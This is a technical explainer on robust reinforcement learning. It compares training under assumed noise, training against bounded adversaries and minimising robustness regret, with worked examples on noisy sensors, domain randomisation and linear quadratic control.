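# Adversarial training or training for unknown noise in robust reinforcement learning

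## What disturbs a policy, and three ways to score it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions, guided by numerical rewards. Engineers use it to train controllers for walking robots, robot arms and vehicles. They do most of the training in a simulator, because real machines are slow and break. A controller that does well in the simulator can fail on the real machine, where the camera may be noisy, a motor weaker than specified or the floor more slippery than in the simulation. Robust reinforcement learning is the study of how to train controllers that keep working despite such differences.

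Robust reinforcement learning methods differ in what the designer assumes about disturbances. Some designers specify the disturbance, as either random noise with a known distribution or an opponent with limited power to interfere, and train the controller under it. Others assume as little as they can and look for a controller whose performance barely changes under unmodelled noise. The two approaches can lead to opposite behaviour in the same situation because their measures of success differ.

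### Policies, returns and training

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the usual set-up in general form. At each step, an agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a new observation. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a robot crossing a room, the state might be its position and speed, the actions its motor commands, and the reward 1 at the door and 0 everywhere else.

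In an MDP, the agent observes the state itself. If it receives only a partial or noisy observation of the state, the model is a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns what the agent observes into a probability for each action, so that $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the probability of action $a$ when the agent observes state $x$. The return of a policy is the sum of rewards that it collects, averaged over many runs, with later rewards counting less:

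$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(x_t,a_t,x_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward function and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return. A policy's nominal performance is its return on the clean problem, with no disturbance.

In a small problem the policy can be a table. When the agent has a camera or a dozen joints, the policy is a neural network, and training means adjusting the network's weights. Policy-gradient methods do this by running the current policy in the simulator and estimating which small change to the weights would raise $J$. The estimate relies on the advantage $A(x,a)$, which is how much more reward the agent collects by taking action $a$ in state $x$ and then following its policy than by following its policy from $x$ onward. Each update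 makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

The size of the update is delicate. If it is too small, learning crawls; if it is too large, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, the algorithm overshoots and performance can collapse. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common policy-gradient algorithm in robotics, deals with this by clipping. Let $w_t$ be the probability of the action taken at step $t$ under the new policy, divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the following objective, which *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) gives in this form up to a change of letters:

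$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(w_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A_t\big)\right]$$

Suppose $c = 0.2$ and the old policy took a good action with probability 0.5. The objective grows as the new policy raises that probability to 0.6, then stays flat, so raising it further in the same update gains nothing. For a bad action also starting at 0.5, the objective is flat below 0.4.

*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) calls PPO the de facto standard for moving policies from simulation to real robots, and *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) still describes it that way. PPO learns only from fresh runs of the current policy, and *FlashSAC* (2026) points out that discarding older experience becomes inefficient as tasks grow in dimension. Methods that reuse old data have started to compete with PPO for that reason. For robustness, the choice of algorithm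 matters less than the fact that a designer can change what PPO optimises by changing only the simulator, for instance by adding noise to the observations.

### Where a disturbance enters

A disturbance is any change to observations, actions or dynamics that was absent from the clean training problem. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi et al., 2025), a benchmark with more than sixty tasks in robotics and control, sorts disturbances by where they occur in the loop between agent and environment.

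An observation disturbance changes what the policy observes. The true state is $x$, but the policy receives a different state $y$, perhaps because a sensor is noisy or its signal arrives late. An action disturbance changes the action after the policy chooses it, so the machine carries out a different one because an actuator is imprecise or broken. A disturbance of the dynamics changes the environment itself, so the same action in the same state leads to a different next state. In the benchmark, for example, the torso length of a simulated robot can shift from 0.3 to 0.5, and gravity or wind can vary.

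Each of these can be random or adversarial. Random noise in the benchmark is Gaussian or uniform by default. An adversary chooses the disturbance in response to the policy, to lower the return. Gu and colleagues include an unusual adversary, a large language model that receives the task description, current state and reward, and outputs a false state for the agent to act on. Disturbances can occur at every step, once per episode or at irregular intervals.

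The boundary between actions and dynamics is partly a matter of viewpoint. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) treats a disturbed action as a change of dynamics, since from the agent's side both mean that actions do not have their usual effect. The survey's important distinction is between disturbed observations and all other disturbances. A false observation affects the future only if it changes the policy's decision at that step, whereas a change in the dynamics directly alters the next state, and therefore what follows, whatever the policy decided.

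That difference makes observation noise the best case for comparing the approaches, so it is the main case from here on. A policy that takes the same action probabilities whatever it observes is immune to every observation disturbance, which gives a designer a definite goal even without any knowledge of the noise. No such policy exists for a slippery floor or a failing motor. Observation noise also changes only the agent's behaviour and leaves the true states, transitions and rewards as they were, so all three objectives below can refer to the same clean MDP.

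### The noise kernel and the disturbed policy

To compare policies under observation noise, a designer needs a description of the noise. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2024) describes it with a noise kernel $T$, where $T(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the agent observes state $y$ when the true state is $x$. With finitely many states, the kernel is a square table in which each row corresponds to a true state and sums to 1. If there is no noise, the table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

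Familiar kinds of noise fit this form. If a sensor adds a random error $\xi$ to the true state $x$, the agent observes $x + \xi$, and $T(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the error equals $y - x$. An earlier version of the work, *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022), expresses noise this way and says that this covers most applications to dynamical systems.

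The agent still applies its policy, but to the observed state instead of the true one. Its behaviour in true state $x$ is therefore an average of what the policy prescribes in all the states that the agent might observe, weighted by how probable each observation is. This average is the disturbed policy:

$$\langle \pi, T\rangle(a \mid x)=\sum_{y} T(y \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid y)$$

Take a robot near a ledge, with three possible states: at the edge, near the edge, and clear of it. Its policy steps forward with probability 0 at the edge, 0.5 near it and 1 when clear. Suppose that when the robot stands at the edge, its sensor reports "edge" 70% of the time, "near" 20% of the time and "clear" 10% of the time. The disturbed policy steps forward at the edge with probability

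$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.2$$

The policy never prescribes stepping off the ledge, but under this noise the robot does so on one step in five. It falls because of the actions the policy prescribes in the other two states, where those actions are sensible.

The disturbed policy is itself a policy on the clean MDP, so it has an ordinary return, $J(\langle\pi,T\rangle)$, which is the return the agent gets under the noise.

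A decision problem with a noise kernel is formally a POMDP, a class of problems with a large theory of its own. An agent that knows $T$ and remembers its past observations can estimate how probable each true state is and act on that estimate. Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume that the simulator provides the true state during training and that noise appears only in use. The designer neither knows $T$ nor has a way to estimate it, and so cannot build such a filter. They also consider only policies without memory, which act on the latest observation alone. This is a practical limitation, because a robot with a memoryless policy cannot average several independent readings of the same quantity.

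The kernel is also limited because it stays the same over time and its errors depend only on the current true state. It can't describe a sensor that freezes and repeats an old reading unless the state includes that reading. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho et al., 2026) separates two kinds of error. "Sticky" errors depend on the state and action and stay fixed for the whole run, much like a kernel. "Non-sticky" errors may also depend on the history, so a disturbance can exploit the policy's memory.

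Jarne Ornia and colleagues treat an adversary as a special kernel that assigns probability 1 to a single false state for each true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard model of such an adversary, the state-adversarial MDP, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They write that the observation probabilities of a POMDP cannot capture the worst case. Both statements are right. For a fixed policy, the adversary's best response is a kernel like any other, and the policy and the adversary merge into one disturbed policy. But if the policy changes, the adversary switches to a different kernel, while the kernel for random noise stays the same.

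### Three objectives

Suppose first that the designer has an assumed kernel $\hat{T}$, from a sensor's data sheet or from a guess. The natural aim is the highest expected return under it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\langle \pi,\hat{T}\rangle)$$

In practice, the designer adds the noise to the simulator and trains as usual on the resulting disturbed MDP, a decision problem with the assumed disturbance built in. For disturbances of the dynamics, the objective is likewise an average, taken over simulators with different masses or friction, and the method is called domain randomisation. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* combines it with PPO and varies the mass and length of robot parts and the friction and slope of the terrain. Schott and colleagues write the general objective as an expectation over a distribution of disturbances, but note that the distribution the agent will meet in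 use is unknown at training time.

A more cautious designer names only a range. The attack budget $\epsilon$ is the largest disturbance that an adversary may apply at each step. In the formulation of Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, the adversary is a function $\nu$ that replaces the true state $x$ with a false one, and no coordinate of the state may move by more than $\epsilon$. The aim is the highest return under the worst such function:

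$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ J(\pi\circ\nu)\qquad\text{where}\quad \|\nu(x)-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every state } x$$

The symbol $\pi\circ\nu$ stands for the policy acting on the adversary's false states. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that steers by satellite positioning, where the budget is the largest position error and the worst false position is the one that sends the car into a wall. They show that a randomising adversary does no better than a deterministic one, so the minimum is also a lower bound on performance under any noise kernel whose errors stay within the budget. The bound isn't guaranteed for larger errors, and Gaussian noise, which has no largest value, occasionally exceeds any budget.

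The choice of budget matters because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the problem can become trivial without a limit. Schott and colleagues describe this for disturbances in general. As the set of allowed disturbances grows, the agent has to cope with highly unrealistic situations, and training ends at a policy that gives every action the same probability. With observation noise alone, an adversary that can show the agent anything makes the observations worthless. The best response is then to ignore them, but that policy may still favour one action heavily.

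Both of these objectives need an input from the designer, either a distribution or a budget. Without one, the designer can ask how much the policy loses when noise arrives. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this loss the robustness regret:

$$\rho(\pi,T)=J(\pi)-J(\langle\pi,T\rangle)$$

A policy is $\kappa$-robust against a kernel $T$ if its regret under $T$ is at most $\kappa$, and maximally robust if its regret is zero. Computing the regret requires knowing $T$. When $T$ is unknown, we hope to find policies whose regret is small for a very wide class of kernels. The inert policy described earlier, which ignores its observations, shows that such policies exist.

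Expected return and worst-case return measure how much the agent earns while the disturbance is present. Robustness regret measures how much less it earns than it would without the disturbance. A policy that earns a lot under noise can still have a large regret if it earns much more without noise, and a useless policy can have no regret because it performs just as badly without noise. Comparisons of robust methods need to distinguish these measures, since "more robust" can mean either a higher return under disturbance or a smaller drop.

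It may seem odd to care about the drop, given that a robot's owner receives the level. The reason is what the designer can measure. Rearranging the definition gives

$$J(\langle\pi,T\rangle)=J(\pi)-\rho(\pi,T)$$

The simulator supplies the nominal performance $J(\pi)$. If the regret is small for whatever noise turns up, the simulator's figure is also a good forecast of performance in use. For the same reason Jarne Ornia and colleagues do not minimise regret by itself. Writing $J^*$ for the highest return that any policy achieves on the clean problem, they look for the policy with the least regret among those that give up no more than a chosen tolerance $\delta$:

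$$\min_{\pi}\ \rho(\pi,T)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)\ge J^*-\delta$$

The tolerance puts a floor under the nominal level, and the regret then measures how far noise can pull the policy down from there.

Regret can also be negative, since noise sometimes improves a bad policy, but this cannot happen when the policy is optimal. The disturbed version of an optimal policy is another policy on the same clean problem, so its return cannot exceed the optimal return.

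Work on adversaries also uses drops in return. Andam and colleagues study the gap between a policy's nominal return and its return under the worst allowed disturbance, which is the robustness regret for the kernel the adversary would choose. They add a penalty to training that keeps this gap small, but their goal is to raise the worst-case return, which is a level rather than a drop.

Kraske and colleagues take a finished policy and a minimum acceptable return, and ask how far the sensor model can drift before the worst-case return falls below that minimum. The worst-case return never rises as the permitted drift grows, so they can approximate this limit by repeatedly halving an interval. They apply the method to problems with tens of thousands of states. It suits a designer who does not know how bad the noise will be but knows the lowest acceptable return. The method evaluates a given policy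 but does not produce one.

### A goal on the left or the right

A small invented example shows how much the objectives can differ. A goal is on the left or the right with equal probability. The agent observes a side, then goes left, goes right or waits. The reward is 1 for going to the side with the goal, −1 for going to the other side, and 0.6 for waiting. There is only one step, so discounting has no effect.

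In use, the sensor reports the wrong side with probability $p$. The noise kernel has two rows:

| True side | Observes left | Observes right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | $1-p$ | $p$ |
| Right | $p$ | $1-p$ |

Consider the policy that goes to whichever side it observes. On the clean problem it earns 1, the most that any policy can. Under noise, its disturbed version goes to the correct side with probability $1-p$ and to the wrong one with probability $p$, for a return of

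$$(1-p)\times 1+p\times(-1)=1-2p$$

Waiting earns 0.6 whatever the sensor reports. The two break even when $1-2p=0.6$, which gives $p=0.2$.

A designer who maximises expected return under an assumed kernel therefore chooses to follow the observation if the assumed error rate $p$ is below 0.2 and to wait if it is between 0.2 and 0.8. A policy that follows with probability $q$ and otherwise waits earns a weighted average of the two returns, so it never beats the better of the two. Above 0.8, the best choice is to go to the side opposite the one observed, which earns $2p-1$. This works because a sensor that is wrong nine times in ten is still informative.

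If an adversary, rather than noise, decides whether to flip the observation, it flips every time against the policy that follows the observation, and the agent earns −1. Waiting still earns 0.6. Inverting the observation also earns −1, because the adversary responds to the policy and stops flipping. By contrast, inverting earns 1 against a sensor that is always wrong ($p=1$).

Every policy except the one that always waits has a worst-case return below 0.6. The adversary can show "left" every time by leaving the observation unchanged when the goal is on the left and flipping it when the goal is on the right. The agent's action then carries no information about the goal, so its moves to the left or right are correct half the time and return 0 on average. If the agent waits with probability $w$ upon observing "left", its expected return is $0.6w$. The same holds for "right" if the adversary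 always shows "right". A policy that does not always wait has $w < 1$ for at least one of the two observations, and the adversary can show that one every time.

Whether any of this applies depends on the attack budget. If the left side is encoded as −1 and the right side as +1, a flip moves the observation by 2. With a budget below 2, the adversary cannot flip the observation, and following it keeps the full return of 1. At a budget of 2, the worst-case return for that policy drops abruptly from 1 to −1, and the recommended behaviour changes from following the observation to waiting.

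Following the observation earns 1 without noise and $1-2p$ with it, so its regret is $2p$. Waiting earns 0.6 with or without noise, so its regret is 0 for every kernel, not only the symmetric one above. The table adds the inverting policy and a policy that always goes left.

| Policy | Return without noise | Return at error rate $p$ | Worst return with free flips | Robustness regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
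| Follow the observation | 1 | $1-2p$ | −1 | $2p$ |
| Wait | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Invert the observation | −1 | $2p-1$ | −1 | $-2p$ |
| Always go left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At an error rate of 0.1, following the observation earns 0.8 and waiting earns 0.6, so an owner who trusts that rate should clearly follow. Yet following has a regret of 0.2, while waiting has none. Both scores are correct because they measure different things. The expected return is what the agent will earn on average if the error rate really is 0.1. The regret is how far the return falls below the simulator's figure, which is 0.2 here but could be as much as 2 at another error rate.

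The bottom row shows that regret alone can mislead. Always going left has zero regret, as waiting does, but earns 0.6 less under every disturbance. The inverting policy scores even better, with negative regret, because it does so badly on the clean problem that errors help it.

A tolerance on the nominal return removes both of these policies and can also remove waiting. The best clean return is 1, so waiting gives up 0.4. If the designer will give up only 0.1, the least regret comes from a mixture that follows the observation with probability 0.75 and waits otherwise. It earns 0.9 on the clean problem and $0.9-1.5p$ under noise, so its regret is $1.5p$, compared with $2p$ for always following. At an error rate of 0.1, the mixture earns 0.75, less than the 0.8 from always following. At 0.3, it earns 0.45 and always following earns 0.4, but an agent that knew the rate would have waited and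 earned 0.6.

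## Training with noise of an assumed distribution

Knowing a sensor's error rate can greatly increase the reward an agent earns. In the left-or-right problem with an error rate of 0.9, inverting the observation earns 0.8, while waiting earns 0.6 and following the sensor earns −0.8. The inverting policy is good only under the assumed noise, and training on the clean problem would not find it because it does worst there.

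The loss from a wrong assumption is just as large. If the true error rate is 0.1, the inverting policy earns −0.8, while following the sensor would have earned 0.8. Smaller mistakes matter too, since inverting beats waiting only if the true rate is above 0.8. Suppose the designer suspects that the sensor is wired backwards, and gives probability $w$ to an error rate of 0.9 and $1-w$ to a rate of 0.1. Inverting then earns $0.8w-0.8(1-w)=1.6w-0.8$ on average, which exceeds the 0.6 from waiting only when $w$ is above 0.875, so a designer who is 80% sure of the backwards wiring should still wait.

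### Estimating the true state

An agent with a memory and a known noise kernel $T$ can estimate the true state rather than only tolerate errors. In the disturbed MDP of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, noise does not affect the transitions, so the agent needs only $T$ and the clean transition probabilities $P(x' \mid x,a)$, which the simulator supplies.

Let $b(x)$ be the probability that the agent assigns to true state $x$, given everything it has observed and done so far. This is its belief. After it takes action $a$ and observes $y$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

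$$b'(x')=\frac{T(y\mid x')\,\sum_{x}P(x'\mid x,a)\,b(x)}{\sum_{z}T(y\mid z)\,\sum_{x}P(z\mid x,a)\,b(x)}$$

The sum in the numerator is the probability of each state after the action, before the observation is taken into account. The factor $T(y\mid x')$ gives more weight to states in which the observation is more likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to future rewards, so an optimal policy can choose actions based on the belief alone.

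Consider an error rate of 0.3. With one reading, the agent believes the observed side with probability 0.7. Going there earns 0.4 on average, so it waits and earns 0.6. Now let it take three readings before acting, each with its own independent error. All three agree with probability $0.7^3+0.3^3=0.37$, and the agent's belief in that side is then $0.343/0.37\approx 0.93$, high enough to go. If the readings split two to one, the belief is back at 0.7 and the agent waits. Its return is

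$$(0.343-0.027)+0.63\times 0.6\approx 0.69$$

Memory has turned a sensor that was not worth using into one that adds 0.09 to the return.

The gain also depends on how errors are related over time. Suppose the error is fixed for the whole run, which Kraske and colleagues call a "sticky" error. Three readings then always agree and carry no more information than one. An agent that wrongly assumes independent errors still computes a belief of 0.93, goes every time and earns 0.4. It does worse than an agent that ignores the sensor, even though it knows the error rate exactly.

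Exact belief updates take a lot of computation when there are many states, and finding the best action for every possible belief is harder still. Robotics engineers usually approximate both steps with one neural network. They give the policy a short history of observations and actions, or a recurrent network with memory, and train it in a simulator that contains the assumed noise. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, explains that such a policy can infer a robot's velocity or a slowly changing payload while it acts. This works only if the history contains informative measurements and the policy learns to use them during training. Lee recommends learned memory when a single observation is insufficient, but not as a default substitute for a good estimator.

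### Randomising the simulator

Domain randomisation applies the same idea to quantities such as mass and friction. The designer describes the simulator by a list of parameters $\xi$, chooses a distribution $\nu$ over them, and looks for the policy with the highest average return:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\big[J_{\xi}(\pi)\big]$$

Here $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the return in the simulator with parameters $\xi$. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to draw $\xi$ at the start of each training run, keep it fixed until the run ends, and train with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

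Because the parameters stay fixed within a run, they act as a hidden part of the state. A policy with memory can work out which simulator it is in, while a memoryless policy has to find one response that suits them all. Sometimes there isn't one. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give an example with a single number as the state, which a controller must keep near zero:

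$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+u_t,\qquad a\in\{-1.1,\ 1.1\}$$

If the control is $u_t=k\,x_t$, the state shrinks only when $|a+k|<1$. This requires a $k$ between −2.1 and −0.1 for $a=1.1$, and between 0.1 and 2.1 for $a=-1.1$, so no single $k$ stabilises both systems. The rule $u_t=-0.21\,x_{t-1}$, which uses the previous state instead of the current one, does stabilise both. The current state is roughly $a$ times the previous one, so it already reflects the sign of $a$, and pushing against the previous state drives the next state toward zero in either system.

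Larger systems use the same effect. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes a walking robot with a module that estimates the properties of its surroundings from its recent states and adapts within a fraction of a second.

### How wide a range

The designer has to supply the noise distribution. In the early version that Josh Tobin and colleagues introduced in 2017, the designer chose by hand how to randomise textures, lighting and camera positions. A detector trained only on those synthetic images located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Some later methods widen the ranges automatically as the policy improves, as OpenAI did when it trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Others adjust the ranges until simulated runs match real ones. According to He and Xu's survey of these methods, designers still set ranges largely by trial and error.

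A very wide range is sure to include the real machine, but it can make the trained policy too cautious. In the left-or-right problem, suppose that the designer draws the error rate uniformly between 0 and $u$, and that the agent has one reading. Following the observation earns $1-u$ on average, which beats the 0.6 from waiting only if $u$ is below 0.4. Training therefore produces a policy that follows the observation if the range is 0 to 0.3, and one that waits if it is 0 to 0.5. Both policies are optimal for their training ranges, but if the true error rate is 0.1, which lies inside both, the policy that waits earns 0.2 less on average.

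Wide ranges also make that answer harder to find, because each simulator gets a smaller share of the training. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, measured the combined effect on 18 simulated control tasks, such as walking, hopping and balancing a pole. They used PPO; SAC, which reuses old experience; and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the dynamics and plans with it. They trained each algorithm without randomisation and at the four levels in the table, whose entries show how far each parameter could depart from its nominal value.

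| Parameter | Narrow | Moderate | Broad | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | ±15% | ±20% | ±30% | −50% to +80% |
| Joint damping | −30% to +50% | −40% to +70% | −50% to +100% | −70% to +200% |
| Actuator strength | ±15% | ±20% | ±30% | −50% to +60% |
| Friction | ±30% | ±40% | ±50% | −70% to +100% |
| Link length | ±5% | ±10% | ±15% | ±20% |

They then tested every policy in 15 fixed environments from the narrow range and 15 from a shifted range. In the shifted range, mass, for example, was 15% to 30% above or below nominal. Near nominal conditions, policies trained with narrow randomisation often did better than those trained without randomisation, but widening the range further could undo the gain. The broad and extensive training ranges covered every shifted test case, yet policies trained on them did not consistently beat those trained on narrow or moderate ranges. All three algorithms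 could benefit from randomisation, and none had a consistent advantage.

A training range that covers the test conditions therefore does not guarantee a better policy. However, Hamed and colleagues tested only in simulation, and they reported the best of several training runs for each setting, which hides any tendency of wide ranges to make training less reliable.

Because of the same trade-off, Lee recommends measuring the important dynamics first, then randomising only around what remains uncertain, with plausible combinations of parameters. An early experiment with a four-legged robot is consistent with this advice. Its gait transferred to hardware only after the engineers had improved their model of the motors as well as randomising the dynamics.

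### Fitting the distribution to data

Recordings from the real machine can replace some of the guesswork. In offline domain randomisation, the designer takes a fixed set of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$, and chooses the distribution that makes them most probable. Fickinger and colleagues use a normal distribution $p_\phi$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and maximise

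$$\sum_{(s,a,s')}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[P_\xi(s'\mid s,a)\big]$$

The policy then trains on simulators drawn from the fitted distribution.

They prove that, as the recordings accumulate, the mean converges to the true parameters and the covariance to zero. The basic theorem gives convergence in probability. It assumes that the transition probabilities vary continuously with the parameters, that the search is confined to a bounded region, and that every recorded transition has at least some minimum probability under every candidate distribution. It also assumes that only the true parameters reproduce the real transitions exactly (identifiability). A further condition on how fast the log-probabilities can change with $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ strengthens the result to convergence with probability 1.

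Identifiability can fail in ordinary cases. If a robot's acceleration depends only on motor strength divided by mass, no amount of acceleration data can distinguish a strong, heavy robot from a weak, light one. A more basic assumption is that the real machine matches one of the simulators exactly. Under that assumption, randomisation is a temporary measure that disappears as the data accumulate. The theorem does not apply if no simulator matches exactly, perhaps because the real joints have some play that the simulators leave out.

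The theorems also give no rate, so a designer cannot use them to work out how many recordings are enough. By comparison, Fickinger and colleagues cite a bound for uniform randomisation over $M$ clearly distinct simulators with runs of $H$ steps. Under this bound, the gap between the best possible return on the real system and the trained policy's return grows no faster than $M^3\log(MH)$. Doubling the number of simulators multiplies the bound by at least eight, which is a good reason to use data to rule some of them out.

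### Average or worst case, with little data and with much

For one class of problems, the linear quadratic regulator, theory gives rates and a direct comparison of randomisation with worst-case design. The state $x_t$ changes linearly, $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$, where $u_t$ is the control and $w_t$ is random noise. The cost is a weighted sum of the squared sizes of the state and the control, and the best controller multiplies the state by a fixed matrix. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) considers a designer who does not know $A$ and $B$ and estimates them by least squares from $N$ experiments. The experiments also give a confidence region, which contains the true values with high probability.

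The designer has three options. Certainty equivalence treats the estimated system as the true one. Domain randomisation minimises the average cost over systems drawn uniformly from the confidence region. Robust control minimises the largest gap, across that region, between the controller's cost on a system and the lowest cost achievable for that system.

With much data, randomisation does better than robust control. The excess costs of the three methods all shrink in proportion to $1/N$, but with different factors:

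$$\text{certainty equivalence and randomisation: } \frac{\mathrm{tr}(HF^{-1})}{N}\qquad\quad \text{robust control: } \frac{d\,\|HF^{-1}\|}{N}$$

The matrix $H$ measures how much errors in the estimates raise the cost, $F$ measures how much information an experiment provides, and $d$ is the number of unknown parameters. Roughly, the trace adds up the harm from each direction in which the estimates can be wrong, while the robust bound counts the most harmful direction $d$ times. With ten unknown parameters of which only one matters, the robust bound is ten times as large as the trace. No method can improve on the trace by more than a constant factor. The robust bound is only an upper bound, so it remains a conjecture that robust control is this much worse, but the experiments agree with it.

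With little data, robust control has the advantage over certainty equivalence. In a system with a single state, $a=1.05$, and a large penalty on control, the state grows by 5% per step if no control is applied. If $a$ is estimated as 1.01, certainty equivalence gives a weak correction of −0.0424, which leaves a growth factor of 1.0076, so the state still grows without limit and the total penalty is infinite. Robust control over any set of values between 0.3 and 1.8 that includes the true one gives a controller that stabilises the system, because one that failed to do so would have an infinite worst-case penalty. For many systems, the guarantee for robust control therefore holds after far fewer experiments.

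Randomisation seems to share part of this advantage. Both randomisation and robust control stabilised a system with three state variables using fewer experiments than certainty equivalence, over 500 random repetitions, and randomisation then improved faster than robust control. But Fujinami and colleagues could not prove the early advantage. Their guarantee for randomisation requires more data than the one for certainty equivalence, because the average cost over a large region might be low even if the cost near the true system is very high.

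The good long-run rate also depends on a confidence region that shrinks as data arrive. The bound on the excess cost for randomisation includes the term $2\,\mathrm{tr}(VH)$, where $V$ is the covariance of the randomisation distribution. If the designer keeps a fixed range, this term does not shrink, no matter how many experiments follow. This persistent term is the linear quadratic counterpart of the waiting behaviour that an agent learns when its training range is too wide.

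All of this assumes that the designer can find the controller with the lowest average cost. Policy gradient is known to do so for a single linear system, but that proof does not carry over to an average of several. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that it still works if the sampled systems are similar enough and training starts from a reasonably good controller that stabilises them all. Even in the most favourable case, the matrices of any two systems may differ by no more than two millionths, in units where the noise and the control cost have size 1. Engineers randomise over far wider ranges, where the evidence that the method works comes from experience rather than this theorem. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) presents a different algorithm that keeps the systems stable and lowers the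 average cost at every step, though it too needs an extra condition to guarantee the best controller.

### Repairing the observation

When the disturbance affects a camera, the designer can train a separate network to remove it and leave the policy unchanged. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called ACO-MoE. The test corrupts the images with rain, snow, haze, motion blur, random pixel noise, low light or heavy compression. At each step, the current corruption continues with probability 0.8 and otherwise switches to another.

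ACO-MoE contains several repair networks and a router that picks one of them for each image. The chosen network corrects the colours and marks which pixels belong to the robot and the objects in its task. The system then replaces everything else with a plain background and passes the result to the policy. The networks learn from pairs of clean and corrupted images. Unlike a Bayes filter, ACO-MoE processes each image without using earlier ones.

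On eight simulated tasks, the corruptions lowered the average return of an existing controller, DreamerV3, from 769 to 562. Placing ACO-MoE in front of the controller raised the average to 730, recovering 81% of the loss. The gain varied widely between tasks. On a running task, the return rose from 13 to 699, compared with 749 on clean images, but on a task that involves spinning an object, it rose only from 483 to 489, compared with 543 on clean images.

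Much of the benefit comes from discarding the background. When Fang and colleagues trained the system without the part of its objective that teaches it to separate robot from background, returns fell by 27% to 84% on seven of the eight tasks. General-purpose image restorers, retrained on the same image pairs, also did much worse than ACO-MoE. On a slightly different set of tasks, the best restorer reached 547 and ACO-MoE reached 760. That comparison somewhat favours ACO-MoE, because the controller had learned from images without backgrounds and the restorers' output included them.

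The 81% result applies to noise of an assumed distribution, because the same seven corruption programs produced both the training pairs and the test images. The controller kept 70% to 97% of its clean return under six kinds of corruption absent from training.

Fang and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm that placed a cube in a box and a cup on a coaster. With artificial motion blur, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts without repair and 35 of 40 with it. In a darkened room with added pixel noise, repair raised successes from 0 to 33 of 40. They chose these two disturbances because the arm's policy was already fairly insensitive to the other five. Even at full strength, rain, snow, haze, pixel noise and compression changed the error in its predicted joint positions by at most 8%.

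## Training against an adversary

Random noise seldom produces the most damaging error. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk with PPO, then changed each of its normalised sensor readings by at most 0.15. Uniform random noise of that size lowered its return from 5,687 to 5,261. An adversary restricted to the same range lowered it to −872, which means the robot walked the wrong way.

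### The worst false state

A designer has to find the worst case before training for it. In the state-adversarial MDP that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, each true state $x$ has a set $B(x)$ of false states that the adversary may show the agent, such as all those within the attack budget $\epsilon$. The adversary chooses from this set by a rule that depends only on the current state and doesn't change over time.

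Suppose that the policy is fixed. Let $V(x)$ be its return from state $x$ when the adversary does as much damage as it can from then on. Then

$$V(x)=\min_{y\in B(x)}\ \sum_{a}\pi(a\mid y)\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,a)\big[R(x,a,x')+\gamma V(x')\big]$$

For each false state $y$, the expression gives the return of an agent that is in $x$ but acts as if it were in $y$, and the adversary picks the $y$ with the lowest value. In the earlier ledge example, an adversary that may report a neighbouring position always reports "near" when the robot is at the edge. The robot then steps off half the time, compared with one time in five under the random noise.

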